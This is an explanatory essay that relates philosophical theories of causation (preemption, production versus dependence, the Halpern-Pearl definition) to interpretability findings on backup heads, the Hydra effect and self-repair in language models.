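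Let b be 1 if the boulder falls, d be 1 if the hiker ducks, and s be 1 if the hiker survives, with d := b and s := max(1 − b, d). In the actual case, all three are 1. Survival depends counterfactually on ducking, because setting only d to 0 changes s to 0. Ducking depends counterfactually on the boulder's fall, because setting b to 0 changes d to 0. But survival doesn't depend counterfactually on the boulder's fall, because s is still 1 when b is 0.

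Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, presents the boulder case alongside one about a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. To find a chain in the assassin case, we must imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-flight. In the boulder case, the chain is already part of the story. If our judgments followed such chains, we should find it easier to see the boulder as a cause than the trainee, but we find it harder. Lewis maintained that the boulder did cause the survival, and that we resist saying so because boulders generally kill hikers.

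Hitchcock prefers to give up transitivity and handle backups by holding their inaction fixed. If the trainee had not fired, and the supervisor had still not fired, the victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot counts as a cause without relying on a causal chain. But we need some restriction on what may be held fixed. In an example Collins discusses, Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, and she notices it and takes cover. If we hold fixed that there is an explosion, then without the bomb Suzy would have had no warning and would have been hurt, so planting the bomb seems to have saved her.

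A less famous counterexample, from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, may matter more for networks. Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts did not cause the ignition, because they changed the flame's color and the ignition depended on its heat. Similarly, an attention head's output is a long list of numbers that can carry several signals at once. Suppose an early neuron affects how strongly a later head signals that the subject is plural, while the model's choice of language depends on the same head's signal that the text is English. Ablating the neuron would change the head's output, and ablating the head would change the choice of language, although the neuron has no effect on the language.

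### Reading the edges of a circuit

A circuit diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output suggests that the output depends on A. Mueller warns that this inference will often fail in neural networks. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has identified two conditions that together guarantee it: A must be able to put B into every state that B can take, and every path from A to the output must pass through B. Single neurons are unlikely to meet either condition, because many others feed into the same B and the number of alternative routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The whole residual stream is the required kind of bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret. The output may still depend on A without this guarantee, so researchers have to test that dependence directly.

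Mueller uses Pythia 70M, a very small language model, to illustrate the problem. In 2024, Marks and colleagues published a circuit the model uses to continue a numbered list, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit's nodes were features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. One feature, in the attention block of layer 3, promoted the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it. The search measured effects on the final prediction, so it did not explain how the model builds this feature.

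Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the difference between two logits, and this time found a chain. Features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers feed features in layer 1 that detect runs of numbers in any order, and these feed features in layer 2 that detect increasing runs. A similar chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to features for commas inside lists of numbers.

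This is good evidence about how the model computes the succession feature. It doesn't show that the detector for "2" caused the prediction of "4" in any given list, because the experiment didn't test whether changing the detector changes that prediction. The new circuit also contained features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts Mueller used. Including every local link of this kind would soon make a diagram unreadable. Mueller suggests that someone who wants to edit or prune a model can focus on the parts that affect the output, but that predicting how the model will generalize requires at least some of the local links.

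### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-documented backups in a language model are in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how the model performs the Mary-and-John task, in which the sentence mentions John twice and the model must supply "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

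The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. The three name movers are heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced the output on the head's direct route to the logits with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names. They kept the other attention heads at their original values, so no backup head could respond to the change. To check what the name movers do in general, they ran representations of names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the five most favored tokens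 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Every type of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any. They knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. To their surprise, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had become the main contributors. They selected the eight with the largest effects, leaving out heads already assigned to another group, and called them backup name movers.

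The eight are a mixed group. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the other two mainly track the wrong name. Wang and colleagues admit that their cutoff, 2% of the logit difference, was arbitrary. Some of the recovery also came from elsewhere. Two heads that normally write against the right name did so less after the knockout, and one of them even began to support it. (Whether the backups are switched on at all, or merely released from suppression, is disputed.)

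Two of the eight backups, heads 0 and 7 in layer 9, cannot be preempted in the way that assassin B is. Two of the name movers are also in layer 9, and the third is in layer 10. Heads in a layer work in parallel, and none receives the output of another head in that layer or a later one. Removing the name movers therefore leaves the outputs of these two backups unchanged. The removal can change only how later parts of the model use those outputs.

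Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work without them. They did not test this, and they left open whether similar compensation occurs elsewhere. Later researchers have measured such self-repair across whole models.

### Agreement under every knockout

The backups showed that a circuit can reproduce a model's behavior and still leave out parts that matter once something breaks. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. Let F(M) be the average lead of the right name in the full model M, and F(C) the lead when only the circuit C is working and everything else is knocked out. Faithfulness requires F(M) and F(C) to be close. Completeness requires them to stay close when we remove the same heads from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the following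 gap should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The simpler check that removing a circuit should destroy the behavior tests only the case where K is the entire circuit.

A circuit that leaves out the backups fails the stricter test. If we remove the three name movers, the circuit can no longer write the name, but the model performs almost as well as before. Faithfulness scores don't reveal this problem and can even be better for the less complete circuit. The full circuit's lead differed from the model's by 0.46, while a simpler circuit, without the backups or the heads that write against the right name, came within 0.1 of the model's lead.

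Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and then a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes gave only small gaps, but the greedy search found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete by its creators' own standard, and it did about as badly on the greedy search as the simpler circuit.

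They also checked that no head in the circuit was superfluous. A head passed if there was some set K of other heads such that removing the head after K changed the lead. All 26 passed, although some changed it by little more than 1%. Allowing K to be removed first is essential for testing backups, which may have almost no effect while the name movers are working.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method of searching for backups. The researcher supplies a set of primary components, and the method looks for others whose removal has a larger effect once the primaries are gone.

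They tested it on the same circuit in GPT-2 small, setting the outputs of removed heads to zero. On their prompts, the right name's lead was 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group costs little because the other group is still there. Removing both does 1.9 times the damage that the separate effects would suggest, while for random sets of the same size the joint loss is about equal to the sum. This is the pattern we would expect from redundancy. (The loss of 0.28 is 11% of the lead, compared with 5% in the original study, which used different sentences and replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.)

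To score a candidate head u, let z be the model's full list of logits, with a subscript for what has been removed. S is the set of primaries, and z₀ comes from the intact model:

- effect of u alone = z₀ − z_u
- effect of u after S = z_S − z_(S and u)
- score of u = size(effect of u after S) − size(effect of u alone)

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gives it. They average this variance over prompts. Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it correctly counts as zero effect. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, however important it is. The eight known backups scored 0.076 on average, and the other candidates averaged close to zero.

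### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements on an intact model can miss a backup entirely. Their example has a primary component, a backup and a component that does nothing. In simplified form, the right answer's lead is

lead = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. The idle component also has an activation of 1, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

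While q is 1, the lead is 1 whatever value b takes. The backup and the idle component have the same activation and zero gradient, and removing either one has no effect. Any score that uses only these three measurements must be the same for both. Once the primary is removed, the lead equals b. Removing the backup then reduces the lead from 1 to 0, while removing the idle component still has no effect. This is late preemption, since b never changes and has no effect on the rest of the network until q drops to 0.

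The proof doesn't rule out finding a backup by examining an intact model. Researchers can also inspect a component's weights, what it attends to, or how its activity varies with that of other components. In GPT-2 small, the known backups attend to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average, even when the model is intact. But researchers can use this clue only if they already know what the backups are supposed to do.

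### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues evaluate each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model, a gradient-based one, scored 0.665, and removing heads one at a time scored 0.603. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758. Much of the improvement therefore comes from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal.

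These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. With 133 other heads in the ranking, a backup can outrank most of them and still be far from the top. Only four of the top eight heads and six of the top 20 were known backups. A simpler method, which also doesn't require removing the primaries, ranks heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers across prompts. It scored 0.93, compared with 0.665.

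A more basic worry is that Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the same three name movers, which favors a method that repeats this knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list using only the intact model, selecting heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list were among the original eight. Gong and colleagues' method scored 0.983 on the new list, while single removals scored 0.444.

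They also tested whether any equally damaging removal would reveal the same backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the loss their removal caused and in how much it changed the output. Removing these sets gave an average score of about 0.40 on new prompts, which is worse than guessing. The method's ability to find these backups therefore depends on which heads are missing rather than on the damage to the model.

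The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of primary component, the scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the primaries together with the heads the method selected did more damage than removing them with random heads. On average, though, a gradient-based method that used only the intact model did slightly better.

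### Stopping the backups from responding

In the most informative experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the eight backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This is Hitchcock's counterfactual, in which the trainee doesn't shoot and the supervisor still doesn't. Removing the name movers without freezing the backups reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29. With the backups frozen, it fell by a further 0.57. The name movers therefore make a difference of about 0.85 when the backups can't respond, three times the drop from ordinary ablation.

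Freezing the eight heads that ranked highest on the new method caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets, whose results varied widely. Freezing the top eight from the gradient-based method caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup, so a large loss doesn't prove that the frozen heads are backup name movers. Many heads evidently adjust when the name movers are removed.

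The heads' direct contributions to the lead point the same way:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads 1.16, so slightly more than half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented backup group. This may help explain why adding the method's own top eight to a circuit without backups worked better than adding the documented ones. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's response differed from the model's by 0.47 with no backups in the circuit, 0.30 with the documented eight, and 0.24 with the method's eight. This checks completeness for only one choice of K.

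### Two questions about a backup

Suppose the model has just completed the sentence with "Mary". A perfectly dormant backup didn't cause this output, but the model would still have written "Mary" without the name movers. Likewise, assassin B didn't kill the dictator, but the dictator would have died even without assassin A.

Ordinary ablation of the name movers measures only how well the behavior survives without them. A loss of 0.28 means that deleting these three heads will barely impair the model, but it understates how much they were doing, since their direct contribution was about nine times as large. Conditional co-ablation identifies heads that would matter if the name movers failed. That evidence alone doesn't show that those heads caused the original output.

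The backups in GPT-2 small are less clear-cut than an assassin who either shoots or doesn't, because they are already partly active in the intact model and take over gradually. They contributed 0.57 to the lead in the intact model, so to that extent they were among the causes of "Mary". The extra 1.11 appeared only after the damage, so it played no part in the intact model's answer. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the backups' output and their effect on the lead rose steadily.

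A claim that a behavior survives the removal of some components also needs to specify which other components are missing. GPT-2 small would still favor "Mary" without its three name movers. Without the eight backups as well, the right name kept about half of its original lead over the wrong one, and the model still favored it 71% of the time.

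## A part's direct contribution and the effect of removing it

Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's score by far less than they directly contribute to it, because the rest of the network compensates. Causal analysis has separate terms for the direct contribution and the effect of removal.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose we replace a head's output h with another value, h\*. The later components normally give outputs m, but with h\* in place they give m\*. If Y(h, m) is the logit that results from a given combination of outputs, the replacement has three effects:

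- total effect = Y(h\*, m\*) − Y(h, m)
- direct effect = Y(h\*, m) − Y(h, m)
- indirect effect = Y(h, m\*) − Y(h, m)

We measure the total effect by changing the head's output and letting all later components respond. We measure the direct effect by making the same change but holding all later components at their original outputs. We measure the indirect effect by restoring the head's original output while holding the later components at the outputs they had after the change.

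Suppose one head adds 2 to the right answer's lead. A later head adds 0.5 when the first is working and 1.7 when it isn't, and everything else adds 1. The lead is 3.5 in the intact model and 2.7 without the first head. Removing that head has a direct effect of −2, an indirect effect of +1.2 and a total effect of −0.8. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total because components add their outputs to the residual stream, but this holds exactly only if the normalization step at the end of the network stays fixed.

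### Reading an output as logits

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a scale S, which grows with the overall size of the numbers in the stream. Leaving out constant terms, the logit of a given token is

logit = (w · stream) / S = sum over all components of (w · output) / S

Here w is the final matrix's list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. Researchers can calculate all these contributions from a single ordinary run, a procedure they call unembedding.

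*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows why this reading approximates the direct effect. If S and the other outputs stay fixed, replacing a component's output c with c\* changes the logit by (w · c\* − w · c) / S. When c\* is zero, the change is exactly the negative of the component's direct contribution. When c\* comes from an unrelated prompt, w · c\* is usually small, because unrelated text seldom promotes the right answer. An ordinary ablation lets S and the later components change, so it measures the total effect.

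Many important components have no direct effect on the prediction. A head that acts at an earlier token position can influence the prediction only if a head in a later layer carries its information to the final position.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's preferred next token. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output at the last position with its output on each of 15 other prompts, one at a time.

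For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. This was unexpected, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also break later layers that use its output. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, where few components remain that could respond to the removal.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and measured every later layer's direct contribution again. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 sharply raised the contribution of the attention block in layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention blocks. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit that the name doesn't quite fit, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the replacement is usually weaker than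 the original.

The MLPs responded differently. Many late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. This also raises the logit, although no component has taken over the ablated layer's function.

McGrath and colleagues then added up all the later changes in direct contribution and called the sum the compensatory effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between this sum and the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance across prompts. That figure measures how regular the response was, not how much it restored. At middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit. The fit was closest at layer 23, but almost all of the response there came from MLPs that suppressed the token less, so it was hardly a Hydra effect in the narrow sense.

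DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of creating the backups in GPT-2 small. The result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the suspicion, but dropout may still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2 small. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, so networks that tolerate such failures do better.

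### Two ways to have no total effect

McGrath and colleagues reduce the two responses to a pair of toy equations. Let u be the input, let x be a component that normally equals u, and let the output be y = x + f(x, u), where f is a later component. We then ablate x by setting it to 0. Two choices of f leave y unchanged:

- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Under erasure, y is 0 both before and after the ablation, because f cancels whatever x writes. Under self-repair, y is u both times, but x supplies all of it before the ablation and f supplies all of it afterward. The self-repair equation is a case of preemption, like the example of the two assassins. The erasure equation resembles the example of the boulder that threatens the hiker and also makes him duck.

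Ablating x has zero total effect in both circuits, and x directly contributes u in both. To distinguish the circuits, we have to measure f's contribution in the intact model, which is −u under erasure and zero under self-repair.

Real components fall between these extremes. For example, the self-repair equation describes only complete removal. In the equation, setting x to half of u raises y to 1.5u, but the backups in GPT-2 small take over gradually.

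### Self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair can also be negative. For a helpful head, this means that removing it did further damage downstream, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

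They found self-repair in many later heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, but it was usually incomplete. For the same head, the loss could be almost fully repaired on one token and not at all on the next, and on some tokens the logit rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it. Head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M made substantial direct contributions, but their size on a given token barely predicted the loss from removing the head there. A rule such as "the network restores 70%" therefore fails for individual heads, even if it describes the average over whole layers in one model.

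Their definition counts it as self-repair when a later component stops erasing the output of an ablated head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. This happens only if the neuron responds to the head. If a third component drives both, removing the head leaves the neuron's −0.7x in place.

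A few such neurons can account for much of the response in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head on the tokens where it contributed most. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

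Rushing and Nanda also consider why self-repair exists. One hypothesis is that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the model's provisional prediction, so later layers correct errors that earlier ones leave. As evidence for this, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if the error had already been corrected. They also report evidence against the hypothesis. For example, heads that continue repeated patterns don't seem to be repaired.

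### How normalization restores part of the loss

Some self-repair occurs without any later component. In the Pythia models, a layer's attention block and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization follows a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for these heads.

To see how this works, let Δh be the change in the head's output and S′ the scale after the ablation. The old logit is (w · stream) / S and the new one is (w · (stream + Δh)) / S′. If ΔDE = (w · Δh) / S is the change in direct effect, then

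change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Subtracting ΔDE gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The last bracket is the logit we would expect after the removal if the scale stayed fixed. When S′ is smaller than S, dividing by S′ instead of S makes this logit larger. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The self-repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, so a 2% change in scale restores more than a third of the 0.5 lost.

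Removing a head that strongly supports the right token usually shrinks the scale, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, which is shorter without it. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero.

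They estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. This is only a rough guide, because some individual percentages were so extreme that they set values below 0 to 0 and values above 100 to 100 before averaging. The average could therefore mean that normalization restored about 30% every time, or that it restored everything in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, although they calculated it as a share of the direct effect.

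Normalization multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot change their order. This kind of self-repair can make the model more confident in the right answer if that answer still ranks first after removing a head. If removing the head puts the wrong answer ahead, dividing by the smaller scale increases the wrong answer's lead.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turn these ideas into a full account of where the lost contribution goes. They study the Mary-and-John task and remove heads that retrieve the right name. In their notation,

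H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that is removed, and H is the resulting fall in the right name's lead. R is the gain from heads that normally suppress the predicted name but do so less after the removal, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the change due to normalization. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits. R accounted for 0.32 of this, B for 0.51, and N for most of the rest.

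They then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order:

| Parameters | Contribution removed (D) | Fall in the lead (H) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
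| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, the correct name's lead increased slightly after the removal. In the three larger ones, half or more of the loss remained. An ablation score from a small model may therefore understate a head's contribution far more than the same score from a large one. The study covers one task, with one training run per size, so we can't yet say that self-repair generally fades with scale.

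The same gap appears without any ablation. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the lead fell by only 0.54. With a better rounding method, which caused smaller losses, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. Engineers therefore can't assume that rounding a small model tolerates will be harmless in a larger one.

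In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on judging statements true or false. They attribute compensation mainly to components that already oppose the signal in the intact model, and find that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues measured the change in a particular later component's contribution, whereas rescaling acts on the whole logit, most of which comes from other parts of the model.

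Self-repair also occurs in networks that don't process text. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data. It skips, repeats or swaps layers and compares the damage immediately after the change with the damage at the end of the network. Later layers often undo large initial damage, but in one model, TabPFN 2.5, they typically don't when the change is in an early layer.

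The evidence is less direct for images. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) reports heads that appear to carry much of the information about the image but can be removed with little effect. It suggests the Hydra effect as the reason but doesn't measure it. Kousar and Zia (*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, 2026) removed blocks from image classifiers that combine attention blocks with another type, called Mamba blocks. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the size of the model. Removing all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time.

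Kousar and Zia tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect by adding scrambled versions of the changes to the same blocks. The combined damage was then only 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum, so most of the extra loss depends on what the blocks compute. But they did not measure the blocks' direct contributions, so their result fits both blocks that compensate when others are removed and blocks that were duplicating one another all along, as in the case of the simultaneous rocks.

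### Production and dependence

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations. The first is counterfactual dependence, as in Lewis's definition. The second is production, in which one event helps to bring about another. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have, her throw produces the shattering even though the shattering doesn't depend on it.

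An event can also depend on something that did not help to produce it. Suppose heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because without it there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain did not help to produce the fire.

According to Hall, production is transitive, works through a continuous series of intermediate events, and is intrinsic to the process, so whether Suzy's rock produced the shattering is unaffected by who else was standing by with a rock. Dependence has none of these properties, but an omission can be a cause in the dependence sense.

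Direct contribution resembles production, and total effect resembles dependence. A name mover's direct contribution in the intact model is the same whether or not a backup would take over in its absence, but its total effect changes with the backup. On this analogy, the name movers produced much of the lead for "Mary", but the lead depended on them only slightly.

Hall also explains that people rarely notice the distinction because normally, when a producer is missing, nothing else does its job. To separate the two relations, we have to invent a backup, such as a catapult that hurls a brick at the window if Suzy drops her hand onto a switch instead of throwing. Trained networks contain many such backups, so researchers can't treat a part's direct contribution and the effect of removing it as interchangeable measures.

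Hall argues that dependence is what matters for decisions. He imagines a weak player who cares only that his team wins, and the team is certain to win without him. The player should stay on the bench, even though he could help produce the victory only by playing. Likewise, an engineer deciding whether to delete a head should look at the total effect of deleting it.

McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* draws a related distinction. When eight soldiers shoot a prisoner and each bullet is deadly, every soldier contributes to the death, but none makes the difference between death and survival. A head can likewise add to a token's logit lead without deciding which token wins. But McDonnell's test for a contribution is whether it changes the effect at all, and a direct contribution can fail that test. In the self-repair equation, removing x leaves y unchanged, although x's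 direct contribution is the whole of y.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Direct contribution measures only the last step of production. The heads in GPT-2 small that detect the second "John" contribute little directly to the answer "Mary", but they are part of the process that produces it. McGrath and colleagues similarly found that whole early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. If production is transitive, these layers helped produce the answer, but unembedding their outputs does not reveal their role.

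Later components can also cancel a direct contribution, just as Suzy's rock shatters nothing if someone catches it in the air. In erasure, one component writes x toward the answer and a later one writes −x, so the first makes a large direct contribution to the answer's logit without raising it. We therefore have to check how later components respond before crediting a component with producing the answer.

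The most serious difficulty is that the direct effect is itself counterfactual, since it depends on what the logit would be if one output changed and all the others stayed the same. The direct effect and the effect of removal are both forms of dependence, and they differ in what we hold fixed. Hall concedes that ordinary causal talk may not divide neatly into his two groups of principles, and direct effects are a good example. Like production, they don't depend on backups, but unlike production, they aren't transitive.

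Some philosophers have tried to define production physically. Conserved-quantity theories, associated with Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, hold that a causal interaction is an exchange of a quantity such as energy or momentum. Suzy's rock passes momentum to the bottle and Billy's late rock doesn't, so the theory identifies the right cause without relying on what would have happened otherwise. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) surveys such process theories alongside five other approaches and concludes that none fully reduces causation to something else.

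*Momentum Attention* (2026) applies a similar idea to the Hydra effect. It compares a network to a system of pipes in which the total flow stays the same when one pipe closes, because the others carry more. If this were right, the remaining components would always restore exactly what the ablation removed. The Pythia models restored anywhere from 32% to 128%. (The equation H = D − R − B − N does always balance, but only because Gupta and colleagues define N as whatever the other terms leave over.)

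The architecture also contains nothing that could enforce such a law. A head adds its output to the stream without taking anything from another component, and any number of later heads can read that output without using it up. The weights stay fixed during an ablation, so they can't adjust to make up for the lost output.

The closest thing to a fixed total is the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the logits. Removing one component's output therefore makes everything else in the stream count for more. But normalization doesn't keep the support for any particular answer constant, so a wrong answer that already leads will also gain.

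## Testing one part while others are held fixed

Many other experiments fall between the total effect, which lets every later component respond, and the direct effect, which lets none respond. We can hold any selection of components at the outputs they actually had and let the rest respond. In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based a definition of actual causation on tests of this kind. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

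### The modified definition

Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome we want to explain, such as the model scoring "is" above "are". On the 2015 definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ are both true of what actually happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and some alternative values x′ for X, such that φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w).
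3. No smaller subset of X meets the first two conditions.

We test a head by replacing its output, holding a set W of other components at their outputs from the original run, and computing the rest as usual. If the outcome changes for at least one choice of W, the head is a cause. W may be empty, so anything that passes the ordinary counterfactual test also counts as a cause here. The third condition excludes irrelevant events, such as the sneeze in Halpern's example of someone who sneezes while dropping the lit cigarette that starts a fire. When the smallest set that passes has several members, each member is "part of a cause".

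The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us set W to values it did not actually have. That alone would count far too many things as causes, so both versions add a sufficiency condition. When we return X to its actual value but keep W at those values, φ must hold, and it must still hold if we also reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

The 2001 version still counted too many things as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, even though nobody fired that gun, because the death would have depended on A if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version excludes this case with a stricter sufficiency condition. The 2015 version doesn't need that condition because it always holds W at its actual values.

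The 2005 definition still had another odd result. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, only A's supporters are causes of the victory. But if we add a third candidate who receives no votes, B's two supporters also become causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one of B's supporters doing the same would have produced a tie. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so under the earlier definitions a head that supported "John" could count as a cause of the model choosing "Mary", merely because it might have supported some third name.

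### Two inputs that are each enough

Take the OR gate Y := max(A, B) with both inputs at 1. If we set A to 0, Y stays at 1 because B is still 1. Holding B fixed at 1 makes no difference, since B doesn't depend on A. Likewise, setting only B to 0 leaves Y at 1. If we set both to 0, Y becomes 0. The pair is therefore the cause of Y = 1, and A and B are each part of that cause.

The earlier definitions let us first set B to 0. Y then depends on A, so A is a cause by itself. The same argument shows that B is also a cause by itself.

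Halpern credits the earlier verdict with being closer to how people talk about such cases, and the new one with distinguishing OR gates from AND gates, where each input passes the test alone. But the difference can be largely verbal. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025), which uses the modified definition to evaluate explanation methods, counts part of a cause as a cause. Under that convention, the old and new definitions give the same verdict on the OR gate. They still differ on the unfired gun and the losing voters, which the modified definition excludes even as parts of causes.

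### A primary and its backup

Now let B act only through a backup C, which switches on when A is absent:

- C := B and not A
- Y := A or C

When A and B are both 1, C is 0 and Y is 1. Y has the same value as in the OR gate for every combination of A and B.

If we set A to 0 and hold nothing else fixed, C switches on and Y stays at 1. But if we also hold C at its actual value of 0, Y becomes 0, so A is a cause. If we set B to 0, Y stays at 1 whatever else we hold fixed, because A is still 1, so B is not a cause by itself. B is not part of a larger cause either, because any set of variables that we could change to make Y 0 must include A, and A is already a cause by itself.

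The earlier definitions give the same result in more steps. Y depends on B when A is set to 0. But the sufficiency condition then lets us reset C to its actual value of 0, and B no longer produces Y.

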